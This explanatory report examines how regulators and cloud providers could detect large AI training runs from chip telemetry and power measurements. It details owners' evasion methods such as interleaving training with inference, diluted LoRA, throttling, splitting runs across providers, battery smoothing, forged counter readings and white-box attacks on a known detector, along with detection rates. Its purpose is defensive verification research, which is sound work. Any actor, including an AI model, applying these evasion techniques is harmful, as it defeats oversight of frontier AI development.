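# How chip owners could disguise AI training from hardware monitoring, and which measurements resist it

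## What monitors can measure and what owners can change

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a paragraph. Both run on the same specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the firms that build the largest models link tens of thousands of these chips in data centres.

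Governments that want some oversight of the most capable models have tended to start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists it first among the properties a monitor could check, because it has proved an indicator of what a model can do. The monitor then has to find out whether a particular building full of chips is training a large model, and the chips' owner, who is best placed to know, may not want to disclose it.

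The owner is the party that runs the chips and must obey the rule; some researchers call it the operator or prover. The verifier is the outside party that checks what the chips are doing. Shavit assumes an owner that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still look compliant. A monitor can deter such an owner without being certain to catch violations, as long as the owner cannot count on going undetected.

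### Why a rule about compute depends on recognising training

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. The government rescinded the order in January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses 10^26 to define the frontier models it covers.

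*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, if the chips deliver about a third of their peak speed. By the same arithmetic, reaching the European threshold in 90 days would take some 6,000 chips.

Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer has and for how long, and the customer can hardly alter those records. Multiplying chips by hours by speed gives what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, which is only an upper limit on the size of a training run. The bill would look the same whether a customer with 60,000 chips for three months trained one very large model, which would exceed the threshold, or did something that would not, such as training a string of small models or serving a chatbot the whole time.

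*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as a process of elimination. Inspectors locate the chips, set aside the sites too small to matter, and account for the activity of the rest until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared work is what the owner claims and that no undeclared work is going on. Both approaches require the verifier to determine whether a given chip was training at a given time.

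Reading the code would show whether chips are training AI, but cloud companies by design cannot normally inspect what their customers run, and rival states would be unlikely to open their models and data to each other. Verifiers therefore have to rely on measurements, such as power consumption, that reveal the kind of work but not its content. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying chips this way would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state tried to evade it.

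### One training step, and one answer

A training step starts with a batch of data. In the forward pass, the chips run the data through the model to produce predictions. In the backward pass, they work back through the model from the errors in those predictions to calculate the gradient, which shows which way each weight should move to reduce the errors. In a large run, each chip handles only part of the batch, so the chips then exchange and combine their gradients. Finally, in the optimizer update, the chips change the weights. A large run repeats this cycle with new batches thousands or millions of times.

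The phases of training differ physically. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. The optimizer update is short and comparatively quiet. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) expect memory speed to limit the update, leaving the arithmetic units with less to do. In their recordings of a single chip, the update was the feature that most distinguished training.

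When chips training together exchange results, every chip must wait for the slowest one, so thousands of them pause at once and the power drawn by the whole installation dips. The regular rhythm of computing and exchange is called the iteration cadence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by around 30 percent during the exchange. A chip training on its own has no other chip to wait for, so the dip almost disappears.

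Some techniques that developers use for legitimate reasons also make training harder to detect from outside. With gradient accumulation, a chip processes several small batches before each update. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of adjusting an existing model, the chip trains only a small set of added weights, so each update finishes much sooner.

Inference runs only the forward pass. The chip first reads the whole prompt in a brief burst of heavy computation, then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which draws less power. Serving software adds new requests to the batch and drops finished ones at every step, which keeps the workload irregular. Heim and colleagues expect the use of a chip's processing cores to stay steady in training and fluctuate in inference. Chips serving a model also need far less bandwidth between them than chips training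 one.

These differences are tendencies, with some exceptions. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a group of servers that only reads prompts, or one that runs a bulk evaluation overnight, may repeat the same computation at regular intervals and look much like training. The threefold energy ratio, which Rahman and Tajdari regard as a constraint no evader can remove, holds per token, but a power meter doesn't count tokens. A chip that serves three times as much text can therefore use the same energy as one that trains.

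### Who controls each reading

Baker and colleagues sort the technical options into features built into the chip, taps on the links between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. For a verifier, the most important differences are who could tamper with the reading and what the owner can alter about it without tampering.

| Measurement | How the verifier obtains it | Who could falsify the reading | What the owner can change anyway |
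|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters (utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clock speed) | Software on the machine polls the chip | The owner, unless special hardware protects the counters | The timing and mix of work |
| Current into a single board | A probe clamped around the board's power cables | Nobody, if the probe is tamper-proof | The timing and mix of work |
| Power of a whole facility | A meter on the supply cable | Nobody, if the meter is tamper-proof | The work, and any equipment between chips and meter |
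| Total energy | Power readings added up over time | Whoever could falsify the power readings | Which work the energy pays for |
| Timed probes | The verifier sets the chip a small task and times the answer | The owner in part, since the task runs on the owner's machine | What else runs beside the task |
| Traffic between chips | A tap on the connecting links | Nobody, if both sides have vetted the tap | What the chips send, and when |
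| Inspection of chips | Visits, and records the chips have stored | The owner, if it can alter the records | Which chips take part, and where |

None of these rows gives the verifier complete information. For example, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) concludes that a power reading alone places only a weak limit on hidden computation.

The table assumes that the evader owns the hardware, but many developers rent chips from a cloud company and control only the software they run on them. The cloud company controls the hardware, the host operating system and the layer that divides machines among customers, so it can read counters and meters without asking the tenant. A tenant can change what it runs but can do very little to tamper with the resulting readings. Some tenants rent "bare metal", a machine with no host software in between. Heim and colleagues note that chip-level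 readings are harder to collect there, although the cloud company still controls the network.

An owner controls all of that and the building as well. Rahman and Tajdari consider an owner the harder of the two to monitor in theory, and their results hold against one only if hardware protection prevents tampering with the counters. Among the largest developers, the cloud company and the AI company are often one firm or close partners, and Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for them to collude on false reports. A verifier would be sensible to treat them as an owner, whatever their contracts say.

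### Forging and shaping

An owner can mislead a monitor by forging, which means reporting false or replayed readings while the chip does something else. Software could return invented numbers when the verifier polls the counters, or play back readings recorded during ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that no improvement to the detector helps against forging. This seems right, since in a replay the detector receives genuine data about permitted work.

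The defence has to come from the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari ask for a path from the counter to the verifier that the owner's software cannot interfere with. They also want a key inside the chip to sign every reading along with a fresh one-time number, so that old readings do not pass as new, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Current chips fall well short of this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that they offer little trustworthy telemetry and that a resourceful adversary can modify or imitate them. Baker and colleagues add that some insecure chips may need replacing, whereas a verifier could fit external sensors to the chips already in place.

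Shaping means changing the work itself so that accurate readings mislead. A probe or meter controlled by the verifier largely prevents the owner from forging readings. The owner is then left with shaping, which interferes with the training. This is the main reason to use sensors outside the chip.

An owner could hide the power pattern of training without tampering with the meter or changing the training itself. Batteries could discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they exchange results, so that a meter on the grid side would record a constant power draw. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the chips' side of the batteries, or metering the batteries themselves, because their charging would follow the same pattern. Finding such batteries proves little, since owners may also install them because grid operators dislike swings in demand.

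Most shaping falls into four kinds.

Padding adds idle time or useless work to alter a reading. For example, an owner might insert pauses of uneven length between training steps to make the pattern in the power record less regular.

Fragmenting splits a run across time, chips, sites or providers. A developer might rent from several cloud companies and do part of the training at each, so that no single company's records show a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank customer who breaks a large deposit into several small ones to avoid a report. An owner can also fragment work inside a single chip by cutting the optimizer update into pieces and scattering them among other tasks.

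An owner can throttle training chips by lowering their clock speed. Their power draw and utilisation may then resemble those of a server with few customers that day.

Interleaving, which some papers call dilution, mixes training with permitted work. A chip might answer requests for most of each minute and train in the gaps, so a recording of it would be mostly real inference. Gargiulo and Kulp, using a probe on the board, and Rahman and Tajdari, using on-chip counters, found that interleaving combined with LoRA was the hardest disguise to catch.

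Kimpson and colleagues also tested a disguise that doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The owner keeps the chips busy with real training and adds no filler, but varies how much data goes into each step to break up the run's rhythm. The drawback is something other than a slower run.

### Measuring a disguise and its price

The detection rate is the share of training that a detector flags. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of permitted work that the detector flags, because a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

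The rarer training is among the monitored workloads, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier catches about 99 percent of training and wrongly flags about 3 percent of permitted work. At those rates, nearly every alarm is correct in a collection like theirs, where more than half the recordings are training, but three alarms in four are false if only one workload in a hundred is training. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate might be prohibitive in practice because of the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. False alarms also add up when a detector runs often. If it gives a verdict every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per verdict produces about three false alarms a day at a site that has done nothing wrong. Researchers therefore usually fix the false-alarm rate first and then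 measure how much training the detector catches.

Detection rates also depend on which disguises the detector was trained on. In a held-out test, researchers train the detector on some kinds of disguise and test it on a different kind, which is closer to what a real verifier would face. The hardest test adds a white-box evader, who knows how the detector works and designs the disguise to evade it.

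Disguising training has two drawbacks for the owner. The first is lost throughput, the drop in training speed measured in data processed per second. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on a single chip and found losses of between 28 and 69 percent. Kimpson and colleagues instead report the extra time a run takes. A disguise that loses 69 percent of its speed makes the run last a little over three times as long, which they would report as roughly 226 percent extra time. If that loss carried over to the 90-day run on 60,000 chips, the run would take nearly ten months, or the owner would need almost 200,000 chips to finish on schedule.

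A disguised training run can keep the chips working at full speed and still need extra data or compute to reach the same model quality. Uneven steps are the clearest example. Past a certain size, putting more data into a single update adds little, so a run that puts much of its data into a few huge updates learns less from the same total. Kimpson and colleagues measured no loss of speed for this disguise, but it needed 93 to 267 percent more data or compute to reach the same quality, although they tested it on a very small model of 30 million weights. The extra training also adds to the operations that count toward a legal threshold, while idle padding does not.

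The losses in speed and data efficiency multiply, so a disguise that halves training speed and doubles the data required needs four times the chip-time. An owner could evade the detector this way and still gain nothing useful, because a rival training openly would finish long before and the slower run would be monitored for the additional months.

Whether the losses from disguising training are prohibitive depends on the owner. Rahman and Tajdari call interleaving and idle padding economically unviable for the largest runs, while Heim and colleagues say only that the losses might be large enough to rule out many disguises. A company racing its competitors probably could not tolerate a threefold slowdown, but a government that wanted one particular model and cared less about when it arrived might accept one. The measured overheads of interleaving also assume that the permitted work has no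 value of its own. An owner with millions of paying customers would run the inference that hides the training in any case, so interleaving could do little more than delay the training.

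## Counters read from the chip

Sensors in Nvidia's chips record how busy a chip is, how hot it is and how much power it draws. Data-centre staff use the readings to spot faults and plan cooling. Any program on the machine can request the readings through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML) software.

These counters are the easiest place for a verifier to start. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them, and polling them doesn't measurably slow the chip. More detailed measurements do slow it. WAVE, a system for working out which family of model a chip is serving, relies on a debugging tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, which is too much for a data centre to leave it switched on. The NVML counters also contain nothing about a model's weights or training data, so a cloud company could collect them without inspecting its customers' work.

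In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the most thorough test so far of whether the counters reveal training. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia.

### Covert mining as a precedent

Computer centres were searching for covert work before anyone proposed to monitor AI training. They often looked for cryptocurrency mining, which can earn a user money while someone else pays for the electricity. Rahman and Tajdari point to a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues detected covert mining from performance counters, using the same types of classifier that researchers now use to detect training. Gangwal and colleagues predicted that a miner might avoid detection by mining less intensively, but would make less profit.

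Power readings worked for this purpose too. *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Copos and Peisert trained a classifier on the power draw of server racks running legitimate jobs, then used it to look for jobs that did not belong. At its best, 97 percent of its positive results were correct and it found 95 percent of what it was looking for. Köhler and colleagues repeated the method on an IBM server with meters at the wall socket. They scored 98 percent on a set of benchmark programs written one way and 85 percent on versions written another way, an early sign that how a program is organised can change its signature as much as its purpose does.

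The comparison with mining makes monitoring look more effective than it would be against AI training in one respect. A miner earns money in proportion to the work done, so mining at half speed immediately halves the income, while a developer who trains at half speed loses only time.

### How the detector reaches a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 gigabytes of memory. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included physics simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The researchers disguised almost half of the training runs. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights.

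During each run they polled nine counters once a second: how busy the processing cores and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the cores and memory, and the data moving in each direction over PCIe, which connects the chip to the rest of the computer.

A single set of readings is weak evidence of training, because many other kinds of work can also push a chip to its limits. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in a separate experiment on one H100, comparing workloads by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 fell inside the range typical of training. A language model reading a long prompt at full numerical precision matched training almost exactly.

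The detector therefore looks at how the readings change over time. It computes 166 figures from each window of readings, which is 30 seconds long in the main results. These include simple averages and ranges, how closely a counter's value resembles its own value a few seconds earlier, whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, how quickly memory fills up, and how much of the time the chip sits idle. Readings taken once a second cannot resolve a rhythm that repeats about once a second, so the detector mostly cannot detect the rhythm of a large run's iterations and has to work from slower patterns.

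These figures go into a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, in this case 400. An algorithm uses labelled examples to build each tree as a series of yes-or-no questions about the figures, and the trees' combined votes give an estimated probability that the chip is training. In the version meant for real use, one forest decides whether the work is AI, and another separates training from inference. The second forest never receives the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an owner gains nothing by holding a training chip at the power level of a typical inference server. Leaving out these levels also makes the detector less likely to mistake a new type of chip for a new type of work.

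### What 98.2 percent accuracy means

Rahman and Tajdari divided their runs into five groups, trained the detector on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with each group as the test group. The detector classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It was almost as accurate with 5-second windows, so it could raise an alarm quickly.

Because the recordings were split by run, the training data included other runs of the same programs and disguises used in testing. The 98.2 percent therefore measures how well the detector recognises programs and disguises it was trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari instead removed an entire undisguised workload from the training data and tested the detector on it, the average was still 97.6 percent.

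The detector also worked well on GPU models it had not been trained on. When trained on eight of the nine models and tested on the ninth, it was right at least 99 percent of the time on undisguised work. It did much worse when trained on only one model, and a detector trained on a consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A verifier would need recordings from a good range of chips, but might not need to collect new ones at every site.

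The weak point in ordinary use is the rate of false alarms. The detector flagged 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the rest. If p is the share of windows that contain training, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a site produces 10,000 windows and one in a hundred contains training. The detector flags 99 of the 100 training windows and 303 of the 9,900 others, so about one in four of its 402 alarms is correct. If only one window in a thousand contains training, about three alarms in a hundred are correct.

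The number of false alarms is also a problem. Each chip produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, a chip with an honest owner would set off about 88 alarms a day, and a site with 10,000 such chips would set off about 880,000.

A verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, which requires no retraining because the forest produces a probability. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set the threshold low and a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers to set it high. The verifier can also wait for several flagged windows in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 35,000 and still catch 97 percent of undisguised training.

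Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A batch job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next, so the verifier would get a long run of false alarms. Waiting for repeated alarms filters out momentary glitches but not permitted jobs that resemble training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied a rule of this kind to readings from an external probe, requiring three flagged windows out of five. Its monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip, which was idle for nearly all of that time. Even with the rule, that would be almost three alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to establish a rate.

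Rahman and Tajdari also say they did not test serving many users at once or running large data-processing pipelines. Both are routine in commercial data centres, so the real false-alarm rate could differ considerably from 3 percent.

### Five rounds against an evader

Most of the study was done in rounds. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing detector caught them, and retrained the detector with the new disguises included. After five rounds they had 20 families of disguise.

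In every round, the retrained detector caught 100 percent of the disguises it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar ones, Rahman and Tajdari left one whole family of disguises out of the training data at a time. The ranges below run from the hardest disguise to catch to the easiest.

| Round | What the evader changed | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining, with that family held out |
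|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How busy the chip appeared | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Memory use; imitation of other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed into inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combined disguises, idle padding, updates spaced further apart | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Work and traffic shifted among chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises built from knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

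Detection in the held-out test averaged 92.2 percent over all 20 families, or 95.2 percent without the two white-box families of Round 5. When they discuss the study, Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2 percent as the held-out average, but that is the result for familiar work. An average over families is of limited use to a verifier, since an evader would choose the disguise that works best.

The held-out results probably overstate how well the detector would handle a truly new disguise. When Rahman and Tajdari hold out one family, its close relatives stay in the training data. They also designed some of the 166 figures after studying particular disguises, so the detector's design still reflects a family even when its recordings are missing. The column for detection before retraining is closer to the situation of a verifier who sees a disguise for the first time. In Round 3, for example, a detector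 trained on nine earlier families caught 48 to 57 percent of the new disguises, while a detector trained on no disguises caught 52 to 60 percent. Two rounds of training on other disguises had not helped against interleaving, and the results improved only once Rahman and Tajdari had examples of it and had added new measurements.

### Which disguises worked, and what gave the others away

In the held-out test, the final detector caught 15 of the 20 families of disguise at least 90 percent of the time. Imitating scientific software or a mining program had fooled the first detector about 80 percent of the time, but it fooled the final one less than 1 percent of the time. Throttling the chip's clock failed 98 percent of the time. Padding a run with idle time failed almost as often, although some of the versions tested left the chip idle 95 percent of the time, which would make a run take twenty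 times as long.

Three disguises that required no knowledge of the detector worked better. The detector caught training only 59 percent of the time when the load was kept so light that the chip looked barely used, 80 percent when software continually adjusted the load to hold the chip's readings at a chosen level, and 87 percent when training was simply interleaved with inference. The first two figures each come from a single version of the disguise, so they are better evidence that a weakness exists than of how large it is.

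The detector caught all four methods of disguising training across several chips at least 99.6 percent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari report that it learned to recognise the effects of the traffic between the chips. None of the nine counters measures NVLink, the fast direct connection between Nvidia chips, so the detector must pick up these effects indirectly through power, utilisation and PCIe traffic. The high detection rate is the most important result for rules about large runs, which always use many chips. However, the tests stopped at eight chips in one machine, and none of the four disguises was designed using knowledge of the detector.

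Rahman and Tajdari credit a few measurements with catching the single-chip disguises that were hardest to detect, including two they added in Round 3: cumulative energy and the correlation between power draw and memory use. Cumulative energy is hard to disguise because training uses three times as much energy per token as inference. The owner can spread that energy use over a longer period but not avoid it, although researchers dispute how tight a limit this sets. The correlation with memory probably resists disguise because a chip in training has to store the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them, which ties computation to memory in a way that inference does not.

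Rahman and Tajdari added the remaining measurement after a disguise succeeded. One evader program had reserved all the memory it would need in advance, so the detector could no longer measure memory filling up as training began. Reserving the memory made its use jump within the first half-minute and then stay flat, so they had the detector measure that jump. Software for serving models often reserves memory in advance too, so the verifier needs many examples of honest serving to tell the two apart. In the same round, Rahman and Tajdari added more recordings of inference on data-centre chips.

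### When the evader knows the detector

In Round 5, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader full access to the Round 4 detector. The evader could study which patterns the detector relied on and arrange the training to avoid them, or run a copy of the detector alongside the training as a warning system. Some of these disguises escaped the Round 4 detector 94 percent of the time. After retraining, the detector caught 87 percent of full training disguised this way when it had no examples of that family of disguises. It caught 43 percent of disguised LoRA training, which has much shorter updates.

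White-box access, where the evader has the classifier itself, looks like the normal case, although Rahman and Tajdari call it a disaster scenario comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. They have released their own classifier and invited others to attack it. Two rival governments that agreed to monitor each other would each want to examine the detector before accepting its results, because a secret program could produce false accusations or have a deliberate blind spot. Once both governments have the detector, both are white-box evaders, so the figures of 43 and 87 percent are the ones to plan around.

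LoRA adjusts an existing model, and a single chip running it performs far fewer than 10^26 operations. The most effective disguise therefore hides the kind of training that compute thresholds cover least, but a rule against modifying existing models would be very vulnerable to it.

A detection rate of 43 percent per window could also be enough over a long run. A chip that sets off the detector in 43 percent of windows for a week stands out from honest chips, which set it off in about 3 percent. This depends on the alarms being spread fairly evenly. The 43 percent is an average over three versions of the disguise, and the detector could still miss one of them nearly every time.

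Verifiers can also store the readings and check them again later. Nine numbers a second from each chip add up to fewer than 800,000 a day, which take up very little storage. Detectors have so far caught every disguise once researchers retrained them on examples of it, so a verifier could expose a run that escapes this year's detector by running next year's detector on the old readings. An owner planning a secret run would have to consider future detectors as well as current ones.

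Rahman and Tajdari ran only one round against a white-box evader, so it is unknown whether further rounds would keep improving the detector. They also leave open whether such an evader can always avoid detection and how much that would slow training. They wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models. An evader able to rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip would have finer control over the chip's readings.

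### Checking a declaration instead of searching for training

A training detector must correctly classify every kind of permitted work, including kinds nobody has recorded. Some researchers have instead tried comparing a chip's readings with a single known reference.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) tests a verifier that compares a chip's power readings with recordings of training. The recordings all came from one chip training Meta's Llama models. The verifier classified training of Alibaba's Qwen models as similar and inference as clearly different. However, it also classified training of an image-recognition network as clearly different, and training of BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. This check could help to confirm that a declared training run is what the owner claims. It would be a poor way to find a hidden run, because an owner could avoid it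 just by making the training look unusual.

Kimpson does the reverse and uses the owner's declared, permitted work as the reference, so anything unlike it raises an alarm. The verifier can build this check without examples of disguises, and an evader has to closely imitate particular declared work, which is harder than avoiding a resemblance to training. But an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be training or a harmless program the owner forgot to list. Kimpson took his readings from a probe outside the chip, and the same approach would work on NVML counters only if the verifier could trust them.

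### Forged readings

Everything above assumes the readings are genuine. A reading passes from the sensor through the chip's built-in software, Nvidia's driver, the NVML library, the program that polls the counters and a network connection before it reaches the verifier. Anyone who controls any of these can replace the reading with a different number.

Cloud companies can already use the counters to check tenants on ordinary rented machines. An owner, or a tenant with a bare-metal machine, could interfere with the counters and so would not need any of the 20 families of disguise.

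Rahman and Tajdari make their results conditional on three safeguards in the hardware, and each blocks a different kind of forgery.

The monitoring program would collect the counters inside a sealed-off part of the chip, or through built-in software that the chip has verified. This protected path stops the owner's software from faking the readings.

Signatures prevent an owner from replacing readings between the chip and the verifier, provided that each key is tied to a particular chip the verifier knows about. Otherwise the owner could run permitted work on one chip and present its readings as coming from neighbouring chips.

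The start-up check has to cover the program that polls the counters, the code that computes the 166 figures, and the forest. Otherwise an owner could install a version that labelled everything as inference and still signed its verdicts correctly.

The parts needed for trustworthy counter readings exist to some extent, but nobody has combined them. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support attestation, in which a chip proves to an outsider that it is genuine and is running approved software, but that protection doesn't yet extend to the counters. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects, Rahman writes that an evader could insert false readings by exploiting weaknesses in Nvidia's libraries or in any operating system running beside the AI work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* concludes that even if the computer hosting a GPU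 runs in a protected environment and records its measurements honestly, the GPU could still misbehave undetected.

Even with all three safeguards, a signature would prove only that the chip sent the reading unaltered. An owner with physical access might try to tamper with the sensor, and a chip the verifier doesn't know about would send no readings.

An independent meter would expose some forged readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer with one GPU to a commercial smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's own power counter during 49 workloads. On undisguised work, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, so the counter was accurate and a falsified one would have stood out. The plug also recorded power use that the chip's counters did not measure. Four of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which raised the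 power drawn by the rest of the computer from the usual 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts.

These results came from one desktop machine. In a data centre, other equipment on a shared power supply could easily mask a 100-watt difference. Still, an owner who forges the counters must keep them consistent with a meter the owner does not control.

Rahman therefore plans to fit a set of consumer GPUs with temperature and magnetic sensors, microphones, a thermal camera and a power cable probe, costing $2 to $400 each. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design published by the institute where he works, also relies on equipment outside the chip and uses network taps as its default source of evidence. External instruments avoid most of the problem of forged counters, but Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that someone has to enter the owner's building to install them and probably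 has to keep watch over them afterwards.

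## The current drawn by a single board

The Nvidia H200 NVL comes on a plug-in card with its own power cables. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published recordings they made by clamping a Rogowski coil around those cables. A Rogowski coil is a loop of wire that picks up changes in the current passing through the loop. It doesn't touch the conductors and needs no software on the owner's machine. It measures only one quantity, while the on-chip counters measure nine, but it takes 10 million readings a second, compared with one a second from the counters.

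Unlike the counters, the coil cannot measure steady current, because it responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles a second. A verifier therefore cannot use its recordings to calculate total energy, one of the measurements that helped Rahman and Tajdari catch disguised training. Kimpson, who used the same model of coil, adds that it misses any current the card draws through its slot in the computer.

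Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 families of language model, with between 4 and 21 billion weights. They made ten five-second recordings of each family doing inference, ten of full fine-tuning, ten of LoRA and ten of training with gradient accumulation. They made another 250 recordings of 25 workloads unrelated to AI, such as sorting, random-number generation and an idle chip, bringing the total to 930. They reloaded the model before each recording so that traces of the previous job could not help the detector. A further 680 recordings covered four ways of disguising training.

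### Why the optimizer update stands out

In the forward and backward passes, a chip mostly multiplies large matrices, which takes many arithmetic operations for each byte fetched from memory. The optimizer update does much less arithmetic per byte. For each weight, the widely used optimizer AdamW reads the weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradients, performs about a dozen operations, and writes the results back.

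Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, count 16 bytes moved for each weight, so the chip does less than one operation per byte. On an H200, they found that two standard versions of AdamW reached 24 and 61 percent of the memory's top measured speed of 4,252 gigabytes a second. At the higher speed, updating a model of 8 billion weights takes

(8 × 10^9 × 16) / (0.61 × 4.252 × 10^12) ≈ 0.05 seconds,

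and for most of that time the arithmetic units are waiting for data. In the recordings, the rapid fluctuations of the current weaken during the update and return when the next forward pass begins.

Training leaves marks besides the update. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a separate collection of power recordings, describes a short forward pass at high power, then a longer backward pass with more variable power. Power also falls to a low plateau each time the chip stops to save a copy of the model.

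Almost all of this variation in current is at low frequencies. In the recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp, frequencies above 20 kilohertz (20,000 cycles a second) made up about 0.4 percent of the signal's power during inference and the forward and backward passes, and 1.5 percent during the update. The phases differed most below 200 cycles a second. This is probably because the chip's work changes slowly by electrical standards. Kukreja and colleagues timed a training step of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which has 32 layers, at 134 milliseconds, so the chip moves from one layer to the next hundreds of times a second. Components on the card that smooth the supply probably also absorb faster changes before they reach the cable.

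When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, the detector's accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent, so a verifier can use a much slower instrument.

A slower instrument may also be easier for an owner to accept. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted a neural network's parameters from the electromagnetic emissions of a GPU's Tensor Cores, the units that do most of its AI arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work, some of it Kulp's own, that reconstructs users' text from a record of which parts of a model the chip activated. An owner could reasonably refuse to let a foreign inspector attach a fast probe to chips running its best model. The verifier could instead offer a probe with a filter that blocks everything above 20 kilohertz and let the owner examine it, although how much such a filter would protect is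 an open question.

### How well the detector sorts honest work

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector uses two random forests in sequence, like the counter-based detector, but its inputs are 30 figures per recording. Twenty-two describe how the signal is spread over frequencies, and eight describe how its strength varies over time, for example how regularly it repeats. None depends on the absolute size of the current.

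In a test on model families it had not been trained on, the detector correctly classified 97 percent of 930 recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55 percent of the time.

The inference recordings cover only part of real inference, because they show chips reading prompts but not generating text. In one respect this made the test harder, since reading a prompt is the same computation as the forward pass of training, and the batch sizes were the same. But memory speed limits text generation, as it does the optimizer update. A commercial server that alternates between reading and generating would therefore have quiet, memory-bound stretches between busy ones, and the detector's training data included no examples of this pattern.

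Each training recording also contained at least one complete update, which real training would not guarantee. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured this by limiting how many small batches a model could accumulate before updating, usually to four. They did not test runs that update less often than every five seconds, which would produce some recordings with no update. A verifier could record for longer, but this would produce more data and delay alarms.

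### Four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then assumed that the owner controls everything on the GPU but cannot touch the probe. They tested four disguises on all 17 model families: throttling, dilution (their name for interleaving), diluted LoRA, and chunking, which scatters pieces of the optimizer update among inference passes.

The table gives the share of disguised recordings that the detector flagged as training. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for the average across model families.

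| Disguise | Detector trained only on honest work | Detector also trained on the other three disguises | Detector trained on all four disguises, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

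Chunking failed completely, even against a detector trained only on undisguised workloads. It targets the most distinctive part of training, but the recording still contains the backward pass and the pieces of the update. Throttling and dilution sometimes fooled that detector, but almost never fooled one trained on other disguises.

Diluted LoRA was harder to detect because its update takes up only about 1 percent of the recording. The detector computes its 30 figures over the whole five seconds, so they mostly describe genuine inference. Examples of this disguise on other models improved detection much more than examples of other disguises on the same models, so an unfamiliar disguise is a bigger problem for a verifier than an unfamiliar model.

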